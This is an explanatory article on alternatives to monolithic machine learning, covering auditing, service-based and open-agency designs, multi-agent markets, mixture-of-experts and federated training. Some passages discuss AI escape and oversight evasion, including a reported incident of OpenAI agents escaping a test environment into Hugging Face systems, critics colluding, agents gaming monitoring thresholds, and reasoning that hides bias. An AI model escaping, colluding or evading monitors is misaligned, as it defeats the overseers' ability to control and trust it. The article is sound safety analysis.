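# Collective, Auditable and Factored Machine Learning as Alternatives to a Single Monolithic Model

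## What is a monolithic learner, and what are the alternatives?

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A monolithic learner is a single network that its developers train and use as a whole, with no part assigned a function in advance. Most large machine learning systems are monolithic, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *EMO* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes how developers usually initialise, train, fine-tune and serve a language model as a single entity.

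Even *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026), which argues for a different design, cites the strong results of large end-to-end models in reasoning, coding and professional examinations. But when such a model turns down a loan application, nobody can point to the component responsible. Some researchers therefore spread learning across many models, some build systems out of parts with separate jobs, and some look for models whose workings a person can check.

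### How end-to-end training works

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and computes one number, the loss:

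L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and x_t for the token at position t. Suppose the passage runs "the bank turned down the loan" and the model gave "loan" a probability of 0.2. That token adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it would have added 0.69. Calculus then gives the direction in which each parameter has to move to bring the loss down, and the program moves all of them a small step that way:

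θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The factor η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this process over a trillion tokens or more. Later rounds of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, use other data and other measures of success, but they also score the output and adjust parameters throughout the network. This training is called "end to end" because it uses the error at the output to adjust everything back to the input, without separate targets for the parts in between.

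The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two networks that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one handles grammar and banking law in separate parts and the other spreads both across all its layers. Training therefore does not reward a network for dividing its work in a way that a person could understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that developers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, that each neuron (a unit that sums weighted inputs) connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

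Ordinary networks develop some structure without being designed to. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), reviews studies that clustered the neurons of such networks and found groups that respond together to particular features of the input. These groups are still some way from being components with distinct functions. The survey reports work by Csordás and colleagues in which networks tended not to reuse a group for similar sub-tasks or combine it with others for harder ones.

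Because of this entanglement, a small change to a monolithic model calls for broad revalidation. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) traces the problem to training on a single loss, which optimises representations, intermediate steps and outputs all at once. For example, a bank that retrains its model to treat seasonal income more fairly has to recheck everything else the model does.

### Collective, auditable and factored learning

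Collective learning spreads learning or work across many models. Someone who asks three chatbots the same tax question and accepts the answer that two of them give is running a small collective system. Each chatbot is still monolithic, and any gain comes from the chatbots making different mistakes.

Auditable learning means choosing or training models so that an inspector can check how they work. A familiar example is a points-based credit score. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, sorts a borrower's data into five categories with public weights, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*). The example is imperfect because FICO keeps the exact calculation a trade secret.

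Factored learning splits a network or a task into parts with separate jobs. For example, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original voice mode of ChatGPT chained a model that transcribed the user's speech, a language model that wrote a reply, and a third model that turned the reply into sound. Anyone with the transcript could have seen whether a bad answer began with a misheard word. But information could get lost between the models (a transcript carries no tone of voice), and replies were slow. OpenAI moved to a single model for audio, and in July 2026 to a voice model that keeps the conversation going and hands harder questions to a separate language model. The product thus went from factored to monolithic to partly factored. The reasons OpenAI gives are speed, naturalness and the freedom to swap in newer models, and they don't include ease of inspection.

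These alternatives sometimes overlap. A credit score made of five categories is both factored and auditable, but a vote among chatbots is collective without being easier to audit than a single chatbot.

Where developers make the split also matters. They can split the network itself, as in a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. The subnetworks exchange long lists of numbers that no person can read directly. Developers can instead split the task, as in factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines this as breaking a reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that people can supervise the steps as well as the final result. The pieces exchange text, but the same monolithic model may carry out every step. Developers can also split the work among agents, which are language models that have a role and tools and act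 over several steps. Agents exchange messages, and the division of work can change while the system runs.

Evidence about one kind of split does not apply to the others. An experiment that finds a subnetwork devoted to legal vocabulary does not show whether a model's written steps produced its answer. Dividing a task cleanly does not separate the functions inside each model, and a full log of messages between agents does not record the computation inside each agent that produced them.

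### Computation, routing and aggregation

*Modular Deep Learning* supplies a vocabulary for comparing such designs. The survey deals with modules inside neural networks, but the same terms fit chains of models reasonably well. It describes a modular system by three functions, which run in order:

α = r(x, t)
h_j = f(x; θ, φ_j) for each module j
y = g(α, H)

Routing, r, takes the input x and the task t and gives each module a score. Hard routing turns each module on or off, while soft routing uses all modules, with weights that add up to one. Designers can fix the routing by hand or let the system learn it. Computation, f, is what a module does with the input, using its own parameters φ_j and any parameters θ it shares with the rest of the system. Aggregation, g, merges the module outputs H into one result, for instance by a weighted average or another small network.

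The survey adds the training setting as another dimension. Developers can train modules with the rest of the model from the start, add them one by one as new tasks arrive, or attach them to a finished model. In 2023 the last approach was the most common for leading models. Their makers trained them as dense, fully shared networks and added modules afterwards, if at all.

A system can fail because a module computes the wrong thing, because the router sends an input to the wrong module, or because the aggregation step merges good outputs badly, so an inspector has three different places to look. Routing was trivial in the old ChatGPT voice chain because every sentence went through all three models. In its successor, a model determines at each moment whether to pass a question on, and an inspector may need an explanation of that choice too.

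### Inspecting and trusting

Inspecting a system means finding out what happened in a given case. Trusting it, in the sense used here, means having grounds to rely on what it will do next. Either is possible without the other. A complete record of the decision about one applicant may reveal little about how the system will decide the next case, and good results on many thousands of varied tests may justify some reliance on a system nobody can inspect.

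Auditability is better defined relative to the auditor, as how well an inspector with stated access and effort can establish what a system did and why. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) leaves out the auditor and defines it as the features of a system, and of the processes around it, that make auditing possible. But the auditor's access also matters. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only query the system, from white-box access to its weights and intermediate computations, and from "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation and internal test results. The same model is more auditable to someone with all three.

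In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the audited model's internals. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, queries and size mattered more than internal access. For detecting whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different question, internal access was decisive. The group result makes sense because the gap between groups is an average over many cases, which an auditor can estimate with enough queries. These were simulated audits, mostly of very small models, so the pattern is more informative than the exact quantities.

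Real inquiries can get much less. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for much more, including incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs.

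Three tests make the comparison between monolithic and decomposed systems more exact.

A system allows attribution if an inspector can trace an outcome to the part or step that caused it. For self-driving cars, for example, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists easier fault-finding among the main advantages of building the software from distinct modules, and maintaining the connections between modules as a significant drawback.

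Faithfulness is how closely visible reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Lending law requires something similar of people. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires a lender that refuses an application to disclose the principal reasons. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses an applicant who earned enough but was refused because the bank could not establish that the income would continue. The bank should not give "insufficient income" as the reason, because that was not why it refused.

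Composition is the question of whether a property shown for each part also holds for the whole. If three steps in a row are each right 95 times in 100, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 times in 100.

### One loan, decided by one model and by three

An applicant earns 3,200 dollars a month on a contract with 18 months to run, and once paid a bill late. In the first version, the bank gives the whole file to one language model, which returns a refusal and a paragraph about high debt relative to income. The inspector has the file, the refusal and the paragraph. The paragraph may describe the debt accurately without giving the reason for the refusal.

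Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven language models judge 2,500 synthetic loan applications, changed one attribute at a time, and looked for attributes that shifted approvals without appearing as a justification in the written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Someone who read only one of the two explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias. The effect is small, and another language model wrote the altered applications, so some alterations may have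 changed more than the intended attribute.

In the second version, the bank uses a chain of three models. A reader turns the file into a table of income, contract length, debts and late payments. A scorer turns the table into a probability of default. A writer compares that probability with the bank's limit and drafts the letter. The routing is fixed, and each model's output becomes the next model's input, so letter = f₃(f₂(f₁(file))).

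The scorer need not be a neural network that nobody can read. Chen and colleagues built one that resembles a small network but consists of ten named sub-scores. Each sub-score estimates the risk of default from between one and four of the applicant's 23 data points, and a second layer combines them:

r(x) = σ(b + Σ α_k r_k(x))

Here r_k is the risk according to sub-score k, α_k is its weight (never negative), b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For one demonstration applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the largest contributions were 1.973 points from past delinquency and 1.947 from the age of the credit accounts. The model calculates its prediction from these contributions, so an explanation built on them matches the calculation. On about 10,000 home-equity credit applications, the model predicted correctly 73.8% of the time, against 73.1% for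 the best neural network tested. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this dataset, but the data came as tidy columns of numbers, unlike most loan files.

Suppose the bank refuses our applicant by mistake. The inspector opens the table, finds a contract length of 8 months where the file has 18, corrects the entry and reruns the scorer. If the risk drops below the limit, the reader model's error caused the refusal. The inspector can't run this check on the single model because it produces no such entry to correct.

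Each step can still hide influences on the decision. The reader model determines what goes into the table and how it is worded. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones, generally without citing tone. They tested whole decisions, not data extraction, but a reader model with the same bias could record an informal applicant's income as "uncertain", and every later step would look correct. The scorer can be fully open and still rely on a data point that acts as a proxy for something the bank is not allowed to consider. If the writer receives the original file along with the score, it can depart from the score for reasons that do not appear in the letter. Giving it only the score and the sub-scores prevents this, but then the letter cannot take account of anything the table left out.

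The log also needs checking. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists complete and intact records among the conditions for checking a claim about an agent. If the reader model ran twice and the log contains only the second table, that entry is intact, but the inspector can't see what happened in the first run.

Good test results for each model in the chain do not show how the whole chain will treat the next applicant. The reader model might be right 95 times in 100 but make nearly all its errors on scanned foreign payslips. The scorer, which the bank tested on clean tables, would still pass its own test, and applicants who submit those payslips would bear most of the wrongful refusals. The bank would find this by testing the whole chain on complete application files, grouped by type of applicant, as it would have needed to do for a single model.

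## Why might many limited systems be safer than one agent?

The bank in the loan example splits a decision into three steps so that an inspector can find mistakes. People who worry about far more capable systems also favor splitting because a single agent that plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals might work against the people who built it. The mathematician I. J. Good raised this worry in 1966, when he asked whether a machine cleverer than any person would be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Much of the later writing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, also described a single machine. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general capability does not require such a machine.

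### General capability as a growing set of services

Drexler calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system may need to know a great deal about chemistry and history, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Training it for quality and efficiency pushes it to spend its computation on the text, because scheming to gain money or avoid shutdown would only slow it down.

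The collection becomes comprehensive when it includes a service that develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a rare type of scan. The development service trains a new model or combines existing ones, tests the result and releases it. Drexler expects AI to speed up AI research in the same way, through separate tools for jobs such as searching for network designs or building benchmarks. The improvement happens in the development process, so no system has to rewrite itself. Each released version can stay fixed, so developers can test something stable.

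Drexler claims that the connections between services can be transparent even if each service is as unreadable inside as any other neural network. People can limit what a service knows and does by controlling what information it receives and which other services it can call. An inspector could also use these connections to trace an outcome to a service, though not to a cause inside it. Drexler does not present the arrangement as safe in itself. People could use services to do harm or to build dangerous agents, and he says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the collection need more study.

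### Separate roles for proposing, choosing and acting

In a later essay on what he calls the open agency model, Drexler describes how such systems could take on large projects. People supply a goal, and several generative models each propose plans for it. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people choose one. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, and further models monitor the results.

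Planning a trip is a small example. A traveller chooses a destination and a spending limit of 2,000 dollars. Three models propose itineraries, two others check the prices and connections, and the traveller picks an itinerary. A booking agent then receives that itinerary and a payment card with the same limit. Drexler is thinking of bigger tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game.

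He also notes that even when the labour is divided, very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The safety argument therefore depends on bounded tasks, visible plans, rival proposals and the absence of a single agent that holds the goals, rather than on the parts being weak.

An agent with an open-ended goal has reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. An agent with a bounded task, such as booking a trip by Friday, gains little from either. But Shah points out that a service with external memory may keep learning or planning while in use, in ways its training did not determine. A harder problem is that bounds on a planning service's work do not limit the consequences of its plan. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai gave the example of a service asked for a cure for cancer, which could finish on time with a plan that involves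 human extinction.

Shah replied that any such scheme would then be in the plan, where people could find it more easily than inside the planner. This only works if people can read the plans. Drexler expects them to be readable, with some caveats, because the components that carry out a plan have to interpret it and because reviewers can reject one that is poorly explained. Dai had already warned that someone in a hurry to build a powerful agent could drop the readable version and have the planner write only for machines. Even a readable plan may not give the reasons for its steps, such as why it puts a factory next to a particular port.

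Having some models compete to get their plans chosen while others compete to find flaws is a partial remedy. A planner with a hidden purpose then succeeds only if every critic misses it or colludes. Drexler considers such collusion fragile as long as the models differ in knowledge and role and the critics have no memory of earlier rounds in which they could have reached an agreement. Suppose each of three critics misses a harmful plan one time in ten. All three miss it one time in a thousand if their misses are independent, but closer to one time in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot.

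The remaining premise is that no component has a lasting goal for the whole project. The planner receives the goal as a prompt and would plan for a different one just as readily. The booking agent has information only about its bookings. If so, people can change the goal between steps, and no component has a reason to defend the old one.

An effective agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. In human life, different people often supply these. A patient who follows a treatment plan at home supplies the goal and the action, while the doctor supplies the diagnosis and the plan. People can also plan for goals they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in.

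A planner without ulterior motives therefore seems possible, but it is less clear whether developers can train a strong one. Training a system to plan well in many domains might give it aims of its own as a by-product. The composition problem also applies to goals as well as error rates, because a system can keep pursuing a goal that none of its parts has. Corporations and ant colonies, for example, can be very hard to redirect even though no single employee or ant keeps them on course.

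### A world model that people understand

Drexler's model relies on people and critics to judge plans well. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple) wants a mathematical guarantee as well. His design separates three tasks, which are learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. He compares it to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it. MuZero's developers did not train its model to be readable, but in davidad's design a group of people must understand the world model as well as scientists understand existing science.

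AI services would write much of this model, and people would review it somewhat as programmers review code. Other services would help people express, in the model's formal language, which outcomes are unacceptable. A planner would then search for a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and a checker would have to prove that the policy is safe enough. In simplified form, the checker has to establish that

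min P(φ | π) ≥ 1 − ε, taken over all P in M

Here π is the policy, φ is the statement that none of the unacceptable outcomes occurs, and ε is the risk that people are willing to accept. M is a set of probability models, because the modellers can't pin down every probability. The policy has to keep the risk within ε even under the least favourable model in the set. If φ holds with probability 0.9999 under one model and 0.97 under another, the checker uses 0.97.

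In Drexler's version, an inspector has to read the plan. In davidad's, an inspector mainly has to read the world model and the list of unacceptable outcomes. If the proof holds, nobody needs to know why the planner chose a policy, so it matters less whether the planner's stated reasons are faithful. AI can speed up the checker, but by design it can't affect whether the checker's result is correct. However, safety then depends on the world model, because the proof guarantees nothing if the real world behaves in a way that no model in M allows for.

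davidad presents the main requirements as hypotheses. People have to be able to build and understand an accurate enough model, to find readable conditions that imply safety, and to make the checking practical soon enough. The trained systems also have to respect time limits, so that they don't lock in a particular future. He finds all of this plausible and expects any failure to show up before deployment. One reader objected that finding the policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI, and that whatever searches for it will put pressure on every weakness in the theorem. In March 2024 davidad called the draft largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA, which he still considers an open agency architecture.

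### If one of the services contains the whole problem

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known objection in 2022. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Soares thinks the hard part is keeping the system aligned when its capabilities suddenly start to generalise, and that Drexler avoids this problem rather than solving it. He expects that splitting AI into services will either lose "the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or give one service enough general capability to bring back the whole alignment problem. He was replying to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

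Drexler's open agency essay allows models of any capability in any role, which answers the objection about weakness. But a planner may then be as capable as Soares fears, so the protection has to come from the critics, the budgets and the people who choose among plans. Drexler claims only that separate roles would make imperfect alignment methods more effective and their failures less catastrophic. davidad would let the planner be powerful but accept only policies that pass the checker.

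Soares is right that neither design shows how to give a very capable system the right goals. Both would still be useful if they worked, since they aim to get safe work out of a system whose goals nobody has verified. But critics much less capable than the planner might not recognise a harmful plan, and equally capable critics might have the same problem as the planner.

The case for limited systems also depends on timing. Soares expects an undivided system to gain capability so quickly that people using narrow services could not stop it. Drexler argues that services will come first, and that people can use them to build strong defences before anyone builds a dangerous agent. Dai asked why people would wait to build an agent when they could assemble one from the services as soon as those existed. Shah thought Drexler would reply that such an agent would not be much more capable than the services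 everyone else had. That reply fails if a unified agent is much better than separate services with the same capabilities.

### Single agents with limits, and the pull of end-to-end training

Critics of the open agency model also point out that a developer can give a single agent a deadline and a budget. An outside payment system can enforce the budget on one agent as well as on ten. Such limits depend more on enforcement than on design, as the escape of the OpenAI agents from their test environment illustrates. The open agency model adds a plan that others can examine before anyone acts on it, and it doesn't let the planner choose which plan to follow. A developer could apply both measures to a single agent, but would then have built part of an open agency.

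A more practical objection is that developers won't keep the parts separate if merging them works better. Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents offered no compelling value over services. Shah disagreed, arguing that end-to-end training had already outperformed structured designs in computer vision and language and was beginning to do so in robotics. He expected services to arrive first because structured designs need less computing power, but he also expected a monolithic agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

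When language models became widely used, sceptics made a similar forecast about agents. They expected developers to rely on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its actions turn out. They also expected more of the planning to move inside the network, where people can't read it. They cited Auto-GPT, an early program in which a language model broke a goal into sub-tasks, as evidence that decomposition barely worked. Others replied that models did much better when they wrote out their steps and used tools, and predicted that this advantage would grow.

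Each forecast was partly right about the systems of 2025 and 2026. Shah was closer about the components, because a single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, where Drexler had imagined specialised systems. Individual agents can also handle longer tasks, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, put most models' limit on software tasks below three hours. In May 2026 METR, which tests AI systems, added Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* at 16 hours or more. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

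Drexler was closer to right about how companies use the models. They sell access to fixed versions as a service. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that already consist of an orchestrator and several sub-agents, and shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, that let agents find tools and one another. Developers also use AI feedback to train new models, so AI improves AI partly through the development process, as Drexler expected. ChatGPT's voice mode moved from separate models to a single model, then partly back.

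Reasoning models complicate the sceptics' forecast. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, yet so far the models still write out long chains of thought in ordinary words, though readable steps don't necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer. Tomašev and colleagues attribute the growth of multi-agent systems chiefly to performance and the need to handle larger problems, and safety was not the main reason for readable reasoning either. A company with those motives has no particular reason to keep the planner separate from its critics or to leave the choice to a person.

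### General capability in a group of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that general capability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. As a small-scale example, they describe a financial report that no single agent could have produced. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs the analysis. The researchers expect such networks to grow because using the most capable model for every task would be too expensive.

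A patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone deciding to build it, so it might never be tested as a single system. It could emerge slowly as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no single member could, and for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis, points out that verifying each agent therefore does not ensure that the whole system is safe.

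Drexler's services and the patchwork are much the same kind of system, and Tomašev and colleagues cite his report as a precedent. They share some of his optimism, arguing that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators can set rules for transactions between agents without having to understand what goes on inside each one. They propose having the agents trade in a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. It describes the default as an unplanned, fully open market in which agents take part in the existing economy.

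The DeepMind proposal has four layers of safeguards:

- Market design sets the rules of exchange. Each agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and its transactions go into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Before high-stakes work it pays a deposit, which it loses if an overseer finds malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous.
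- Baseline safety sets conditions for entry. An agent has to resist manipulation, for instance, and allow authorised people to stop it.
- Monitoring covers the network as a whole. Some of the thresholds stay secret, because agents could learn to operate just below known ones.
- Regulation adds liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm responsible when no single employee is.

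Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures do not yet exist in working form. They also describe problems that better engineering may not remove. A dangerous system could escape through any connection that makes the market useful to the outside world, and the number of transactions could overwhelm the people meant to approve them. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Anyone who gained control of the central registry and monitoring systems could switch off the protections.

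The layers also need to fail independently. Tomašev and colleagues say their defences would be robust if the failures were largely uncorrelated, but they expect that many agents may be copies of one base model, which makes coordination easier. Some of the proposed contracts use an AI judge to decide whether an agent has done its work properly. If the judge is built on the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's blind spot and approve faulty work, in which case the agent gets its deposit back.

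## How can one model be built from separable parts?

The agents in such a market are separate programs, but each may run on a monolithic language model. Developers can also divide the network itself, usually with a mixture of experts, which many large language models already use to save computation. To train, replace or remove the parts separately, developers must make further changes to the training, and some methods separate the parts more cleanly than others.

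### The mixture-of-experts layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main components each. Attention lets the numbers that represent a token take in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a router, which is usually a single matrix. For a token with representation x_t, the layer computes:

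p_t = softmax(r(x_t))
K_t = the k experts with the largest values in p_t
y_t = Σ p_t(i) E_i(x_t), summed over the experts i in K_t

Here r(x_t) is the router's scores, one for each expert, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights, multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores for the token "loan" are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so the layer computes 0.61 E₁(x_t) + 0.22 E₂(x_t) and skips the other two. Some versions rescale the selected weights to add up to one, and some include a shared expert that processes every token.

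*Modular Deep Learning* calls the scoring and selection of experts routing, the work the experts do computation, and the weighted sum aggregation. Every layer has its own router and experts, so a token can pass through a different combination of experts at each layer. Most experts are idle for any given token, so the model can have many more parameters than it uses at once.

### Why a few experts can't do the work alone

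A router that starts out favouring certain experts tends to go on using them. The others get no training signal, so they don't improve, and the router continues to pass them over. *Branch-Train-MiX*, discussed below, calls them dead experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which described the sparse form of the layer, added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many processors and the busiest one holds up the rest. A common form of the penalty today is

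L_LB = n Σ f_i P_i

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average weight the router gives that expert. With four experts and one selected per token, a perfectly even split gives 1. Sending every token to the same expert with full weight gives 4. The training program adds a multiple of this number to the ordinary loss, which pushes the router to spread tokens around.

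The penalty's effect depends on which tokens are counted. Training runs on many processors at once, and each usually calculates the penalty on its own micro-batch, which contains only a few texts. If a micro-batch consists of three computer programs, the penalty is lowest when all the experts share the work, so no expert can specialise in programming. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Demons in the Detail* and counted tokens over the whole batch instead. An expert can then process mostly code, as long as other texts keep the other experts busy. The change also improved performance in models of up to 42.8 billion parameters.

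Wider counting allows experts to specialise by subject but does not make them do so. Ai2 trained a standard mixture of experts, apparently with wider counting, to compare with its EMO model. It then kept only the experts that each subject used most and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Accuracy fell from 42.4% with all 128 experts to 30.8% with 32 and 24.6% with 16, about the same as guessing. This is partly because experts in standard models respond largely to surface features such as prepositions and punctuation, which occur in texts on every subject.

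### Training experts on chosen subjects

The most direct way to get a mathematics expert is to train a model on mathematics. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, with no communication between the runs. Then they combined the three copies and the original into a single model. At each layer, the four feed-forward networks became four experts, and a new router selected two of them per token. They averaged the attention layers and other remaining parameters across the four models. A final round of training on 80 billion tokens from all the subjects taught the router which experts to use and adjusted the averaged parameters.

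Each separate copy had lost some of the original's knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the code copy scored 29.9, compared with 58.5 for the original. The merged model avoided most of this loss. It averaged 47.9 across the tests, compared with 40.7 for the original and 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same additional data.

The experts' labels were a poor guide to how the merged model used them. Without load balancing, the model relied heavily on the mathematics expert for everything and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, the code expert dominated on both code and mathematics. The model sent grade-school word problems mostly to the code expert and the original Llama, and used the mathematics expert more on a harder mathematics test. An inspector who saw the code expert active on a grade-school word problem would therefore have no reason for alarm.

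The final round of training also makes the parts harder to separate, because it adjusts the whole model on everyone's data. Deleting the code expert afterwards would therefore not remove the influence of the code data. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept the experts fixed during this round, average performance hardly changed. Developers could do the same, but the router and attention layers would still learn from all the data, and somebody would have to hold all of it in one place.

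### Training on data that its owners cannot share

Hospitals and banks often can't hand over their records. Federated averaging is an older way to train on such data. A server sends the current parameters to every participant, each participant trains them for a while on its own data, and the server averages the versions that come back:

w_{t+1} = Σ (n_k / n) w^k_{t+1}, summed over the participants k

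Here w^k_{t+1} is participant k's version, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total. Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for some parameter. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2. The server sends out the new parameters and the next round begins.

When hospitals train a model together by averaging their contributions each round, the result is still a monolithic model in which no part belongs to any one hospital. A hospital that leaves can't withdraw its contribution, because every later round started from an average that included it.

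Each hospital keeps its records, but the parameters it returns can still reveal something about them. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's parameters from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. In the example, the three weighted values, in hundredths, are 2, 12 and 6. Suppose the random numbers are 50 for the first and second hospitals, 31 for the first and third, and 14 for the second and third. The hospitals then send 2 + 50 + 31 = 83, 12 − 50 + 14 = −24, and 6 − 31 − 14 = −39. These add up to 20, the correct total, and no single message reveals anything useful to the server if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

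Secure aggregation also hides the returns from an inspector. Suppose the second hospital has mislabelled its scans, or an intruder there sends parameters designed to make the model miss a particular disease. Tests of the finished model may reveal the fault, but the server receives only a sum, so nothing in its records connects the fault to a hospital. The server could add up the returns in small groups to narrow the search, but this would also reveal more to it about each hospital's data. The hospitals could keep unmasked copies for a later audit, but the auditor would then have to rely on records kept by the hospitals being audited.

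*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) attributes the limited use of federated learning for language models to two problems: keeping participants synchronised adds a lot of overhead, and the resulting models perform worse. In the paper's alternative, each data owner trains a separate expert at its own pace, starting from a public model. The owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward networks, and freezes one of them along with the attention layers. Training changes only the other expert and its entry in the router. Because every owner trains with the same frozen public model, the finished experts also work reasonably well with one another. Without this shared frozen model, the merged model scored 38.8 on average, compared with 46.7 for the full method.

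The router comes together in a similar way. It is a matrix with one row per expert, and each owner supplies a row. The row starts as the average numerical representation of some of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it. A token's score for expert i is

r_i · x + b_i

where b_i is a negative constant. The constant makes the private experts harder to select, because during training each of them competed only with the public expert and never with the other private ones. To merge the model, a developer stacks the rows and adds the experts. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes one row and one expert from each layer.

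Shi and colleagues used seven datasets as stand-ins for private collections, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. The merged model had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active for each token. It averaged 52.4 across the benchmarks, against 42.4 for the public model. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8. An unrestricted mixture of experts scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation but only half the data, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the computation. Keeping the data apart therefore lowered performance modestly.

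Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its performance on unrelated tasks. In the basic recipe, removing an expert removes its owner's data completely, because no other parameter was trained on that data. An optional step after merging weakens this guarantee slightly. Developers can tune the whole router on public texts that a classifier has picked for their resemblance to each private collection, so the private data affects which texts the router's other rows learn from. The guarantee also doesn't cover text that appears in another collection. If a Reddit post quotes a news article, the quoted words may remain in the Reddit expert after the news expert is removed.

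A FlexOlmo expert is a separate file that an inspector can test, unlike a masked federated update, but anyone else with the model can study it too. To measure how much private text leaks, Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generated ten continuations for each. At least one continuation nearly matched the original for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same data and 0.1% for a public model trained on none of it. For sensitive records, they recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the parameters can reveal about any single record. Each owner can decide separately whether to use it.

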